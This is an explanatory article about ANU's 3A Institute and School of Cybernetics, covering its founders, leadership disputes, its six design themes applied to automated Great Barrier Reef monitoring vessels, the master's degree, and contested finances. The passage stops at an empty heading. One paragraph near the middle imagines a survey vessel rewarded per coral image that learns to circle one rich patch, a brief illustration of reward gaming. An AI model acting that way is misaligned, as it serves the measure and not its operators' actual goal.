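# The 3A Institute and the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University

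## From institute to school: the founding and the directors

The School of Cybernetics is a teaching and research school at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist and former vice-president of the chip maker Intel, founded it in 2017 as the 3A Institute (3Ai) to create a new branch of engineering for machines that run on artificial intelligence (AI). ANU turned the institute into a school in 2021. Katherine Daniell, a water-policy researcher who trained in engineering, arts and public policy, now directs the school.

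The school runs a one-year master's degree in applied cybernetics, a doctoral programme and short courses for individuals and organisations. ANU describes the programmes as an extension of computer science and engineering that draws on philosophy, history, business strategy and design ethnography, the close observation of how people use the things designers make. Bell led the university from January 2024 until she resigned in September 2025, during a fight over budget cuts.

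### Cybernetics and cyber-physical systems

Cybernetics is the study of control, communication and feedback in machines, living things and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s, after the Greek word for a steersman, and steering is still the easiest example. A helmsman sees on the compass that the wind has pushed the boat ten degrees off the chosen heading, turns the rudder, and checks the compass again. Feedback is this return of information about the result of each action, which guides the next one.

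A thermostat does the same job without a person. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 17. A simple controller sets the heat in proportion to the gap:

heat = k × (target − reading)

Here k is a number the designer picks. As the room warms, the gap shrinks and the heater produces less heat. On a cold day the room will settle slightly below 20, because at exactly 20 the heater would be off and the room would cool. If k is large and the thermometer is slow, the room can overshoot because the heater is responding to an outdated temperature reading.

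Both faults come from the whole loop, including the house, rather than from the heater or the thermometer alone. The same equipment will behave differently in a draughtier building, or with a tenant who opens the window whenever the radiator gets hot, even if nobody touches the controller. Much of what the 3A Institute later argued about AI is a version of this point.

The loops can also include people. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were part of Wiener's circle from early on and attended the Macy conferences, the New York meetings where the field took shape after the Second World War. The British theorist Stafford Beer later applied cybernetics to companies and governments. His best-known maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does, meaning that an organisation's results are better evidence of its purpose than its mission statement. The ANU School of Cybernetics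 marked the approach of Beer's centenary, in September 2026, with a commemorative deck of cards.

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on the physical world in a loop, as the helmsman does. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and software works out how soon the two will collide and applies the brakes. The car slows, and the radar measures the new distance.

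The term does not mean the same thing as AI. A spam filter may use AI but moves nothing in the physical world, while a digital thermostat acts on the physical world but need not learn anything. The institute was mainly interested in the overlap, machines that make some decisions for themselves and also have physical effects.

### The 3A Institute

Bell was born in Sydney, took a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Stanford University, and then spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley. According to *Dist. Professor Genevieve Bell* (2023), a profile from the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, she helped guide product development and social science and design research at Intel. A company that sells processors worldwide has reason to employ an anthropologist, because people in different places have different ideas about what a computer is for.

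Bell returned to Australia in 2017. ANU's Vice-Chancellor, or chief executive, was then Brian Schmidt, an astronomer who had shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan* reported at the time that she was the first of five appointments under the Vice-Chancellor's Entrepreneurial Fellows scheme. ANU also made her the first holder of a chair named after Florence Violet McKenzie, Australia's first female electrical engineer. The new institute was part of a ten-year plan to build up engineering and computer science at the university. Its co-founder was Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

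The institute took its name from its first three themes, autonomy, agency and assurance, and later added three more. It was the first of ANU's "innovation institutes", which The ANU School of Cybernetics describes as structures alongside the established research and teaching programmes where staff could try new kinds of education and new ways of putting research to use. The master's degree began as a pilot at the 3A Institute.

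Descriptions of the mission varied somewhat. Policy Forum's *Katherine Daniell*, a contributor profile from her time as the institute's research lead, refers to "a new applied science to 'manage the machines'". The school's history refers to a new branch of engineering centred on cyber-physical systems and AI. ATSE's profile adds that the purpose was to bring such systems to scale "safely, sustainably and responsibly".

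Scale matters because engineers control most of what surrounds a machine in a laboratory, but not outside it. According to the school's history, once a technology leaves the laboratory, many organisations and governments adopt it, it connects to other intelligent systems, and it ends up in places far from where its designers worked. Each of these changes alters the loop. The designers of the braking car, for example, may have tuned its brakes on wide suburban roads, where an object ten metres ahead usually means danger. In a crowded market street, something is always ten metres ahead, and the same setting could leave the car unable to move. If a thousand such cars shared one motorway, each would react to the braking of the others, and a test of one car on one road would reveal neither problem.

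The institute's staff also concluded that deciding when a car should brake is a social, regulatory and public policy question as well as a technical one, and that the answer will differ with each use and setting. They wanted engineers to treat such questions as part of the job, and to ask whether a system that could be autonomous should be.

There was precedent for a new branch of engineering, since electrical and chemical engineering both grew up around industries that older training did not cover. But several existing fields already worked on parts of the institute's problem. Safety engineers study how systems fail, human factors specialists study how errors arise between operators and machines, and systems engineers study how parts interact. The institute's claim to novelty therefore rested mostly on combining these concerns and on including social science from the start of a design. That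 is a reasonable case for a new course, but a new branch of engineering would normally also need methods that practitioners share and some way for an outsider to tell good work from bad.

Bell worked in the technology industry as well as the university while she led the institute. In June 2023 ATSE still listed her as a vice-president and senior fellow in Intel's research laboratories, alongside her ANU post, a seat on the board of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and membership of the Prime Minister's National Science and Technology Council. These connections gave the institute unusual access to business and government for its size.

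### The school and its wider aim

The school was established in 2021, with Bell as director. Its public launch came nearly two years later, on 29 November 2022, the date OpenGov Asia gives for the official opening. Teaching was well under way by then, since the master's degree dates from 2019.

At the launch, Bell and Julie Bishop, then ANU's Chancellor (the chair of its governing council), opened the refurbished Birch Building in front of more than 200 people, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Launching Cybernetics at ANU*. On the second day, visitors could watch the Australasian Dance Collective perform with drones, join a discussion of data and social outcomes with the Paul Ramsay Foundation, or take part in a workshop that critically examined popular stories about AI. Bell also started a professional network for people who use cybernetics at work.

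The school took on a wider aim with its new name. Its current statement of purpose, *We are committed to helping Australia and Australians navigate major societal transformations*, presents cybernetics as a way to manage large social changes through training, policy work and responsible approaches to new systems. AI-driven machines are now one of many cases it considers. In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *6 months in the Director's chair*, an interview from September 2024, Daniell said the school was moving in a related way from explaining "what is cybernetics" to working out "how we can use cybernetics".

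The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2024 Pause - Rewind - Celebrate* (2024) lists a wide range of activities. Staff announced online training with Standards Australia, the national standards body, on a new international standard for how organisations manage AI. They also took on projects about leadership and governance in the Murray-Darling Basin, Australia's largest river system. A doctoral student studied adaptive lighting for towns. Angie Abdilla, a professor at the school, worked with two colleagues on Indigenous protocols for AI. The school gave its first honorary doctorate to Jasia Reichardt, who curated the 1968 London exhibition *Cybernetic Serendipity*.

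This breadth makes the school harder to judge, though it can be defended if cybernetics is a way of looking at components, connections and change over time, which suits a river basin as well as a robot. A branch of engineering for cyber-physical systems has a fairly definite test, which is whether it helps people build safer machines. Help with "major societal transformations" is much harder to check. The 2024 list, which is the school's own end-of-year celebration, records what staff and students did, including short courses for over 600 participants, but includes little about what changed as a result.

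### The directors

Bell was director from 2021 to 2023. In September 2023 ANU announced that she would succeed Schmidt as Vice-Chancellor at the start of 2024. She would be the first woman in the post (Havergal, 2023, *Ex-Intel vice-president to lead Australian National University*). By then she had served as interim dean of the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics, which then included the school. The school is now part of the College of Systems and Society.

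An acting director led the school in the weeks between Bell's departure and late March 2024. In the September interview, Daniell mentions the acting director without naming them and credits the school's leadership team with "keeping the school going" in the meantime.

Daniell's term began on 25 March 2024 and was to last two years, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024). The announcement calls her director, the interview six months later calls her interim director, and ANU's staff profile, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, uses both titles. Nothing suggests that the duties differed. Daniell stayed on after the two years ended in March 2026, and a school news item from 4 September 2026 still refers to her as director. The terms of her extended stay are unclear.

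Daniell had been there nearly from the beginning when she was appointed. She had led research at the 3A Institute and was the first convenor of the master's degree, from 2019 to 2022. Unlike Bell, who came to cybernetics from the technology industry, Daniell came to it from work on how rivers are shared among many parties. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Professor Katherine Daniell* lists more than 100 academic publications, including four books, and a seat on an expert panel that advises the Murray-Darling Basin Authority on water and climate. Much of her research concerns how to involve people in making the policies that affect them.

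In September 2026 she was elected a vice-president of the International Federation for Systems Research, an umbrella body for learned societies in systems science and cybernetics (Future Campus, *Appointments & Achievements*, 2026). This suggests that she, and perhaps the school, is respected among people who already work in that tradition. It has less bearing on whether engineers who build AI systems have taken up the school's ideas.

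### Bell as Vice-Chancellor, and her return

Bell became Vice-Chancellor in January 2024. That October the university began Renew ANU, a restructuring meant to cut its annual operating budget by A$250 million, or 16.5 per cent of its total 2024 spending, by January 2026. The plan was to save A$100 million on staffing, partly by merging academic colleges, and A$150 million elsewhere.

Opposition grew through 2025, particularly to forced redundancies. On 11 September 2025 Bishop (2025), in *Message from the Chancellor*, told staff and students that Bell was resigning. In a statement in the same message, Bell said that the university still had work to do and that she did not "want to stand in the way of that". She planned to take leave, including study leave, and then return to the School of Cybernetics as a distinguished professor. Shteyman and de Silva (2025), in *Top uni executives face the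 music after chief quits*, reported that staff at a meeting that day cheered the news. Rebekah Brown, previously the provost, became interim Vice-Chancellor and promised to review the savings programme.

Accounts differ on whether Bell left voluntarily. She said that leaving was her decision, though not an easy one. The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, an article critical of the school's finances, says the university forced her out less than two years into a five-year contract. Reactions to the change were also split. Times Higher Education's *Removal of ANU v-c 'sets precedent for political meddling'* quotes one complaint in its headline, and also reports the National Tertiary Education Union's argument that the council had been too slow to act.

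Two official reviews followed in 2026. The national auditor, the ANAO, found that the university was not in immediate financial crisis and that the ANU Council had approved the A$250 million target without clear evidence that it was necessary or achievable. The council accepted the recommendations but denied having misunderstood the scale or urgency of the problem. Times Higher Education's *Conditions placed on Australian National University registration* (2026) reported that in September the higher education regulator placed conditions on ANU's registration, including a two-year programme under outside experts to strengthen its governance. Both reviews concern the university's governance and are not judgements on the School of Cybernetics.

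After Bell returned to the school, ANU suspended her in January 2026 over allegations of serious misconduct connected with a colleague's promotion, as Campus Review's *Genevieve Bell suspended over alleged misconduct* reported. Jane den Hollander, a former vice-chancellor of Deakin University, conducted an independent investigation into three allegations and found on 25 March 2026 that they were not substantiated. ANU reinstated Bell the next day, according to Future Campus' *The Week That Was* (2026).

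Press reports of the suspension appeared only in mid-April, about three weeks after it ended, so many readers will have seen the allegations but not the result. The account of the result comes from Future Campus, a higher education newsletter, which had asked ANU for a statement on the finding but had not received one by its deadline. ANU did tell the newsletter in April that Bell remained a distinguished professor at the School of Cybernetics and was on study leave.

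## The institute's questions, applied to machines that monitor the Great Barrier Reef

### The case for a new branch of engineering

Bell's case for the institute starts from everyday machines. In a podcast from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, she recalled being asked what AI was during a dinner at a mine in the Pilbara, in Western Australia. Her answer included smart lifts and driverless mine trucks. In *The New Cybernetics*, an ANU School of Cybernetics interview, she said AI was also entering trains, the electrical grid and human bodies. *Why we need a cybernetic future* (Bell, 2020) focuses on the time before any general intelligence or singularity, when AI is good enough to go into many machines and makes imperfect decisions that affect people's lives.

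On scale, the institute argues that a machine's risk depends on who adopts it, where they put it and what they connect it to. Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) therefore argued that policymakers should spend less effort on defining AI and more on understanding the systems that contain it.

Bell then argued that today's professions "come up short". She said that lawyers try to regulate combinations of technology they do not understand, programmers are unsure how a machine will act on their code's output, and engineers of driverless cars do not know the social and political setting of transport. She compared the present with the early days of the railways, when engineers had to work out how to make large numbers of steam engines safe.

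This step is the weakest, since Bell offered examples rather than evidence about what engineers learn. The Pilbara itself also provides a counterexample. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of a national robotics roadmap, reports that mining companies there have used driverless trucks and drills for decades, and that they engaged early with the state regulator on a code of practice that operators now use around the world. They did this with existing kinds of engineers and regulators. However, a mine is an easier case than a city street because the company controls who comes near the trucks.

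Bell and her colleagues concluded that AI-driven machines need a profession of their own. Daniell (2020), in *Building a new branch of engineering*, argued that no single discipline could produce it, and borrowed a food comparison to describe ways of combining disciplines. In a salad each ingredient stays as it was, in a casserole some dissolve into the sauce, and in a cake, which was the institute's aim, none can be recovered. Its staff tried to "teach it into existence", revising the courses as students made links between fields, rather than designing the discipline on paper first. Daniell admitted that nobody yet knew whether the result would be a radical departure or "just another turn of system science".

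Bell proposed cybernetics as the foundation because it treats people, technology and the environment as one system. She says researchers lost much of that breadth in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name and took up the narrower aim of making machines simulate intelligence. In *Touching the future*, Bell described an older model, the Brewarrina fish traps, curved stone walls that Aboriginal people built in the Barwon River in New South Wales thousands of years ago. The walls depend on knowledge of the river and its fish, and on the generations of people who maintained them. They are good evidence that such a system can last, but they don't show whether a course in cybernetics can teach people to build one.

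### The six themes

The institute's main tool is a list of questions. In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute* (2019), staff said they had begun to set out the ideas behind the new branch over the previous twelve months. Bell, Daniell and McLennan had published an early version of the questions that August. The questions originally covered autonomy, agency and assurance, and staff later added interfaces, indicators and intent.

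| Theme | What it covers | Some of the institute's questions, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far a machine runs without step-by-step control | How does an autonomous system differ from an automated one? What must designers consider when a machine takes over a human process? |
| Agency | How much power to decide the machine has, and who answers for the result | If it learns, may it change its own behaviour? Who can override it? |
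| Assurance | Justified confidence that a system is safe and works as intended, and the means of obtaining it | Which laws apply, and are they adequate? How can its makers reassure the public? |
| Interfaces | The points where people and the machine meet | How will people know that they are dealing with AI? |
| Indicators | The measures of performance and success | How should its makers account for unintended consequences? Could the choice of measure change the system's purpose? |
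| Intent | The purpose of the system and the interests behind it | Why does it exist? Whom does it serve? |

Autonomy and agency are hard to distinguish. In 2019 Bell and colleagues classed making decisions without an operator as autonomy, and acting on behalf of others and bearing responsibility as agency. The ANU School of Cybernetics later listed decisions without human intervention under agency. Engineers elsewhere have had similar trouble. SAE, an American standards body, left the word "autonomous" out of its 2018 scale for self-driving vehicles, partly because the word obscures how much a vehicle depends on networks and maintenance. Devitt and colleagues draw a clearer distinction, using "automation" for a pre-defined task in predictable surroundings and "autonomy" for operation under significant uncertainty.

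### The study with the Australian Institute of Marine Science

In late 2018 the 3A Institute proposed a study to the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), which monitors the health of the Great Barrier Reef. The reef's marine park is about the size of Italy, and AIMS relied heavily on collecting and processing data by hand. This was slow and expensive, and safety rules limited what divers could do. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cyber Physical Systems in Practice*, AIMS planned to use more autonomous vehicles above and below the water. It aimed to double its yearly output of information in half the time and at half the unit cost, which would leave the total cost unchanged.

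The researchers studied AIMS's move to automated underwater systems rather than the performance of any one vehicle. They interviewed scientists and technicians, collected stories about the technology's origins, and analysed how people in the organisation talked about it. They also used critical systems heuristics, a method developed by the Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich. The analyst asks who benefits from a system, who controls it, whose knowledge counts and who is affected without having a say. For each question, the analyst compares the present answer with what it ought to be, which helps expose unstated assumptions.

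The researchers' main finding was about trust. Interviewees said one reason they trusted data collected by divers was that divers have worked on the reef and can use experience and common sense to spot mistakes. The researchers also observed that divers inspired more confidence than the automated equivalent simply because they are human.

An engineer would want to know that the staff had more confidence in divers than in machines, because a team may ignore good data from a machine it distrusts. But neither published account compares the errors of divers with those of machines, so it is impossible to tell whether the staff were right to prefer the divers. Neither account gives the number of interviews.

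There is no sign that AIMS changed a design or a procedure as a result. In June 2020 the research fellow Zena Assaad, writing up the project for the school, described it as at an early stage and promised regular updates. The roadmap chapter, to which she also contributed, still described the work as ongoing in 2021. No final results appear to have followed.

AIMS now has *ReefScan*, a family of automated monitoring systems. In *Use of autonomous vessels for coral reef monitoring*, Harvey, Davis and colleagues (2025) described a self-steering catamaran with two cameras that follow the depth of the reef. They meant it to supplement manual surveys, and the method still needed validation. In *Low-cost, Small, Portable Autonomous Vessels for Coral Reef Monitoring*, Counsell, Barlow and Olsen (2026) adapted a cheaper commercial craft. By September 2026, in *Autonomy and Seabed Imaging Pipelines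 for Large-Scale Reef Survey*, Barlow, Olsen and Chennu were calling autonomous vessels a mature technology. Their problems were now how to handle far more raw data and how an organisation used to crewed boats and divers should maintain and run the new machines. The second problem shows that the 3A Institute was right to look at the organisation as well as the equipment.

### A survey vessel under the six themes

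ReefCat, a vessel that surveys coral by itself, shows what the questions can reveal. AIMS (2026) describes it as a three-metre electric catamaran that weighs 450 kilograms. In the discussion below, the facts about ReefCat come from AIMS, the point about trust in divers comes from the 3A Institute's study, the target for output and cost comes from the school's account of that study, and the rest is illustration.

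**Autonomy.** ReefCat can run for at least ten hours and cover a whole reef in parallel strips. Following a planned strip is close to automation, but avoiding an unexpected boat takes more autonomy. To avoid obstacles, the vessel uses lidar (laser distance measurement) above the water and sonar below it. Designers could miss, for example, that a diver who notices a strange white patch beyond the survey line can swim over to look, while a vessel that takes over the job will continue along its strip unless somebody has programmed it to turn.

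**Agency.** AIMS expects one operator to oversee several ReefCats at once. If three raised an alarm in the same minute, the operator could deal with only one, so the designers must decide in advance when a vessel should stop by itself and who else can stop it.

**Assurance.** The study helps here, because if staff trust divers for their ability to catch mistakes, AIMS needs another way to catch a vessel's mistakes. It could, for example, send divers to repeat a random sample of the vessel's sites, though the study does not propose this. The law is less settled. Devitt and colleagues reported that in 2021 the rules for crewed ships also applied to vessels without a crew, which generally could not meet them and had to operate under exemptions. In 2026 AIMS still expected to wait for the regulations to develop further before launching ReefCat from land.

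**Interfaces.** An operator can follow ReefCat's measurements live over several communications links. In a hypothetical encounter at night, a fishing crew would know only what they could see of such a vessel. They might radio it and wait for a reply, so it would need lights or markings to show that nobody is aboard.

**Indicators.** AIMS's target counted output, cost and time, and a vessel could meet it while giving a distorted picture of the reef. Suppose the software labels each point in an image as coral or not coral, and is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases. If c is the true share of coral, then:

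measured share = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

A reef with 30 per cent coral will appear to have 34 per cent. If the true share falls to 20 per cent, the measured share will be 26 per cent, so a loss of ten points will look like a loss of eight. Scientists can correct for this if the error rate stays constant, but not if it shifts without their knowledge, for example because the software confuses bleached coral with sand. The error rate here is invented but realistic. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Accelerating global collaboration on monitoring and protecting coral reefs* puts the accuracy of ReefCloud, AIMS's image-analysis system, at 80 to 90 per cent, and its speed at 700 times that of manual analysis.

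**Intent.** On a mission near Cairns, ReefCat surveyed ten sites, and a machine-learning model used the images to find good places for baby corals. Recording the reef's health over decades is a different purpose, because it requires returning to poor sites as well as promising ones. In another hypothetical example, if planting projects funded most of the voyages, the record could make the reef look healthier than it is.

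Marine scientists now raise several of these issues themselves. At its 2026 conference, the Australian Marine Sciences Association held a panel on how marine science should use AI. The panel covered transparency, trust and Indigenous people's control over data.

### The questions beside safety standards

The institute's questions are good at finding problems, but they do not show when a designer has solved one. If asked who can override the vessel, one team might point to a stop button on the mother ship and another to two independent cut-offs on board. The questions set no standard for judging whether either answer is good enough. They can also reveal a conflict between aims without helping to resolve it. For example, AIMS can cover more reef for its money with one operator for five vessels, but it gets closer supervision with one operator for each.

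Safety engineers have a more definite procedure. Under the machine-safety standards that Devitt and colleagues describe, designers first assess the risk, which determines how they must build the control system. Higher levels of risk require redundant controls with fault detection. If a propeller cut-off fails one time in a thousand when needed, two such cut-offs will fail together one time in a million, provided their failures are independent. Water in a shared compartment could disable both, so designers must also look for common causes. Fault detection alerts the operator when one cut-off is broken while the other still works.

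Some of these standards set numerical limits. IEC 61508, an international standard that the mining companies also use, has four levels of safety integrity. At the third, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours on average. Australian law also expects engineering to reduce a risk before anyone relies on human behaviour, so a guard around the propeller comes before a warning to swimmers. Bell's comparison with the railways also supports engineering requirements, because trains became safer partly through firm rules for brakes, signals and boilers.

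Devitt and colleagues found that the main robotics standards do not cover systems that learn, and that a certificate issued before sale loses its value if owners keep updating the software. They suggested running automatic checks while a robot is working. Bell's complaint about existing engineering is right on this point. But the main thing missing is a technical method for limiting the errors of a machine whose behaviour changes, and the six themes do not provide one. The human side is less neglected than Bell implied, since system safety, as the chapter describes it, already includes operators' workload, an organisation's safety culture and changes over a system's life.

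The institute argues that people must ask why a system exists and whom it serves before they can specify it. Bell and colleagues called purpose the most important aspect of a system, and the school says that intent, though last on its list of themes, is "in some ways the first". In *The New Cybernetics*, Bell gives the example of an app that finds a sweater to match a pair of pants. She wants its designers to ask whether they want the world of fast fashion, credit cards and data trails that comes with it. A safety standard would not prompt that discussion, and a survey vessel could meet every standard and still collect pictures that nobody needs.

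The questions are a good place to begin, but a branch of engineering would also need a way to turn the answers into a specification. Some later work at ANU has moved towards one. The ANU Defence Institute's *Theory to Practice* (2024) treats safety and trust as standards of operation, and looks for measures, procedures and boundaries that could demonstrate them. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad argues that trust in AI ultimately depends on how reliably and safely people can use it for its intended purpose, a view most safety engineers would share.

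The six themes also leave out how to train a model to have the goals its makers intended. The questions about intent concern the aims of the people who commission and build a system, but a model that learns from rewards can acquire a different aim. Suppose engineers who want a thorough survey reward a vessel for every image that contains coral, and the vessel learns to circle one rich patch all day. The questions about indicators might lead the engineers to notice that the reward was badly chosen, but they would still need methods for choosing a better one, checking what the model had learned, and predicting how it would behave on an unfamiliar reef.

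Bell had little patience with the more extreme fears about machines' goals. In a 2023 interview with Alice Gibb of the advisory firm Brunswick, she described a room full of clever people telling her that robots would inevitably kill everyone, and traced the idea to science fiction. But the vessel that circles one patch of coral doesn't need superhuman intelligence to do so, so the omission matters even for the ordinary machines the institute set out to study.

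## The master's degree and the dispute over its cost and marks

The Master of Applied Cybernetics was the institute's main test of whether it could establish a new branch of engineering by teaching it. The staff had planned to spend three years on case studies before offering a degree. In early 2018 Bell told them to start much sooner, because she expected the world to have changed a good deal by 2021. They began recruiting in 2018 and held the first classes in February 2019.

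### The pilot and the later rounds

According to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), staff chose 16 students for the pilot and offered them all scholarships. The staff wanted people who would take risks, cope with uncertainty and work with others very unlike themselves, not only those with the strongest academic or professional records. Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank helped support the students, suggested ideas for them to explore and introduced them to people in industry.

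The students came from theatre, economics, medical device regulation, physics and teaching, among other fields. Later intakes were limited to fewer than 20 people, who were chosen as a group. The John Monash Foundation's *3A Institute launches Master of Applied Cybernetics program for 2021* says the aim was a mix of backgrounds, experiences and demographics. A good applicant could presumably be turned down because the group already had enough people with a similar background.

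Classes in the pilot ran until November 2019, and each student then did a final project with an industry or research partner in early 2020. Staff used video diaries, surveys and review workshops to revise the courses during the year. The second round, in 2020, took in students from more countries and moved online after a few weeks because of COVID-19. The degree also became shorter. Prosple's course listing, *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, says an earlier version took a year and a half, while the 2021 rules in ANU's *Master of Applied Cybernetics* set the length at one year.

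In its call for applications, *2021*, the 3A Institute told candidates that this was their last chance to join the experiment and that the programme would settle down in 2022. But the experiment continued. Daniell called the 2022 round the "fourth prototype" in the John Monash Foundation's *John Monash Scholars design a world-first graduate program*, and ANU still registers the degree as a research project, with the students as co-investigators.

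It is hard to learn much about what works from an experiment of this kind, because each round had different students and courses, and the second also had a different classroom. The 3A Institute's *3Ai’s shortlisting in the AFR Higher Education Awards* (2020) reports that whenever staff adjusted one part of the programme, they saw changes elsewhere in it. In the Menzies Foundation's *Transformative leadership education*, staff describe "deep personal learning and change" among the students, and credit part of it to the "productive discomfort" of working with people who have other values and vocabularies. These observations come from people who designed and taught the course. They had no comparison group, and they report no measure of what students could do before and after.

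### The courses and the machines

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics Application pack for study in 2027* describes the current design of the degree. Students spend about 40 hours a week on it, about 12 of them in class, and take four compulsory courses. One teaches them to frame questions about a technology before trying to solve a problem with it. Another uses case studies and applies most of the institute's six themes to planning, running and maintaining systems. The third, *Building Cyber-Physical Systems*, lasts all year and counts for half the degree. The fourth is a 140-hour placement with an outside organisation, and students pass it by keeping a journal.

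The first two courses had "cyber-physical systems" in their titles in 2021 and now have "cybernetic systems" or "cybernetic practice". The change matches the school's move from a branch of engineering to a wider aim. The pack describes the master's as a degree "in the field of cybernetics" for applicants who ask whether it is in science or engineering.

Applicants submit a portfolio piece in any form, and some have sent songs, poems and computer games. Fifteen years of skilled work can stand in for a first degree. Applicants do not need to know how to code, so the building course starts with the basics. Henein's *The many machines of the Masters of Applied Cybernetics* describes how the 2021 students spent their first week with a pen plotter, a robot that draws by moving a pen over paper. Their first task was to write one line of code to finish a letter A. Later they added a camera and programmed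 the plotter to play noughts and crosses. They found that code that worked in simulation did not always work on the real machine.

In another exercise, students had to get a small wheeled robot out of a maze. Its only sensor detected collisions. One group, the iterators, had little time to prepare but could run their code on the robot repeatedly. The planners had longer to think and could watch the iterators fail, but could run their own code only once. To the staff's surprise, it was the iterators who got the robot out.

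The exercise had only one maze and two groups, so it is an anecdote, but it illustrates feedback well. The result is also slightly awkward for a course about safe machines, because engineers can't let a driverless truck crash until the code is right. Those who build dangerous machines have to be planners for the failures that matter most. They use simulations and test tracks to recover some of the iterators' advantage, but the students had already seen the limits of simulation with the plotter.

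Students then build prototypes, alone in the first semester and in groups in the second. Groups in the first cohort made a pill box for people with complicated medication schedules and an app to guide visitors around the National Botanic Gardens, according to the 3A Institute's *Making and breaking things* (2020). Some students had never written code before. The account also says the group work led students to think about data security and how to decommission a system, which beginners' projects rarely cover.

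The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026) presents six projects from halfway through the year. One of them, Pear Pie, by a student named Nicola, is a modular home system that supports executive functioning, the mental skills people use to plan, start and switch between tasks. It works off-grid, runs its computing on devices near the user, and learns how their capacity rises and falls.

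Pear Pie builds on the homeostat, a machine the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made in 1948. The homeostat had four units, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the centre. Because every unit affected the others, a push on one needle could disturb all four. When a needle strayed too far, its unit kept switching to different settings at random until the whole machine settled.

A home system cannot search so freely, because someone has to live with each wrong setting. Suppose it sends reminders and counts how many the user acts on. A week of ignored reminders could mean that the user is exhausted and needs fewer of them, or that the user has a friend visiting. Ashby could see from the needles whether the homeostat had succeeded, but the designer of a system like Pear Pie cannot read a person's capacity directly and must choose something measurable to stand for it.

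### Graduates and the first doctorates

Half of the first cohort wanted to go on to a doctorate, and by mid-2020 six of the 16 were doing so. In January 2026 the school announced its first two doctoral graduates, both of whom had taken the master's degree. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026), Lorenn Ruster, a former strategy consultant, studied how entrepreneurial organisations can put responsible AI into practice. Ned Cooper, who had worked in technology infrastructure and human rights law, wrote a thesis on participation in machine learning research and development. Cooper did part of the research at Google, on projects that helped shape how people develop and govern speech and language tools. Cooper is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, working on human-AI interaction and AI governance.

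These two careers are the clearest evidence that the degree can lead to research on AI. There is less evidence about the other graduates. The application pack says that some have taken senior roles in digital technology, data and AI in governments, non-profits and industry, but gives neither names nor numbers. In *How the ANU Master of Applied Cybernetics shifted the way I thought*, Vido (2022) credits the degree with developing his thinking about the challenges of technology. The alumni the school highlighted at the end of 2025 had appeared in a television series, won an award for science communication and written about AI literacy. The original experiment was meant to produce people who design, test or regulate AI-driven machines, but the school does not appear to have published how many graduates do so.

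### What the school costs

The case against the school rests mainly on leaked internal documents and data from an anonymous whistleblower. The journalist Julie Hare reported most of it in the *Australian Financial Review* and later in The Hare Report. *Inside ANU’s School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper Woroni, takes its figures on marks from Hare's reporting, so it does not independently confirm them. ANU asked Woroni to retract the article. Woroni instead amended it in January 2026 and apologised for failing to put claims about scholarships, staff-to-student ratios and appointments in context.

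The leaked figures for 2023 compare cybernetics with two other schools. They count cybernetics students as equivalent full-time students, so each part-time student counts as a fraction of one.

| School | Students | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or loss per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 28.2 | A$258,000 | about A$7 million | loss of A$228,000 |
| Computing | 1,700 | A$60 million | A$35 million | surplus of A$15,000 |
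| Music | 138 | A$3 million | A$6 million | loss of A$22,000 |

The cybernetics figures look inconsistent at first, because A$7 million divided by 28.2 is A$248,000, while the documents give expenses of A$237,000 per student. Rounding explains the difference. The documents also give the school's margin, its loss as a share of revenue, as minus 2,494 per cent. If E stands for expenses:

(258,000 − E) / 258,000 = −24.94

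E is then about A$6.69 million, or A$237,000 per student. Revenue was about A$9,000 per student, which leaves the A$228,000 loss shown in the table. The Hare Report gives the loss as A$238,000 elsewhere, apparently by mistake.

The figure of A$237,000 per student covers all of the school's spending, including research, so it is not the cost of teaching one student. The measure also makes any research-heavy school with few students look expensive. But even if only a third of the school's spending went on teaching, that would be A$79,000 per student, compared with about A$43,000 per student for the School of Music's entire spending, including research.

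Low fee income accounts for some of the loss. Woroni reports that the first 16 students each had a tax-free scholarship of A$50,000, and that most students now have one of A$34,000. ANU declined to tell The Hare Report how many scholarships it had awarded or where the money came from, saying only that industry and general revenue usually fund them. The ANU School of Cybernetics also offered Commonwealth supported places in 2026, for which the government pays part of the cost. If it offered them in 2023 too, the revenue figure may or may not include the government's share. Higher fees could not have closed the gap, since twenty domestic students paying the full 2027 fee of A$39,925 would bring in about A$800,000, or 12 per cent of what the school spent in 2023.

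A former senior ANU academic, who spoke to The Hare Report anonymously, defended such a loss in principle. Universities are not-for-profit organisations, and profitable courses pay for others that matter academically or strategically. ANU sets budgets for whole colleges, so the School of Computing's A$24 million surplus could support cybernetics, whose loss would use about a quarter of it. The former academic saw a possible strategic case for the loss if the school was meant to attract students from many disciplines and increase the number of master's or research students.

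Cross-subsidy is normal, so a course need not pay for itself, but that leaves open how large a subsidy is reasonable. The argument from growth is also hard to reconcile with a degree that admits at most 20 people a year. Under Renew ANU, the university proposed cutting staff at the School of Music and redesigning the school on grounds of cost, although it lost only about a tenth as much on each music student as on each cybernetics student.

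### Staff and student numbers

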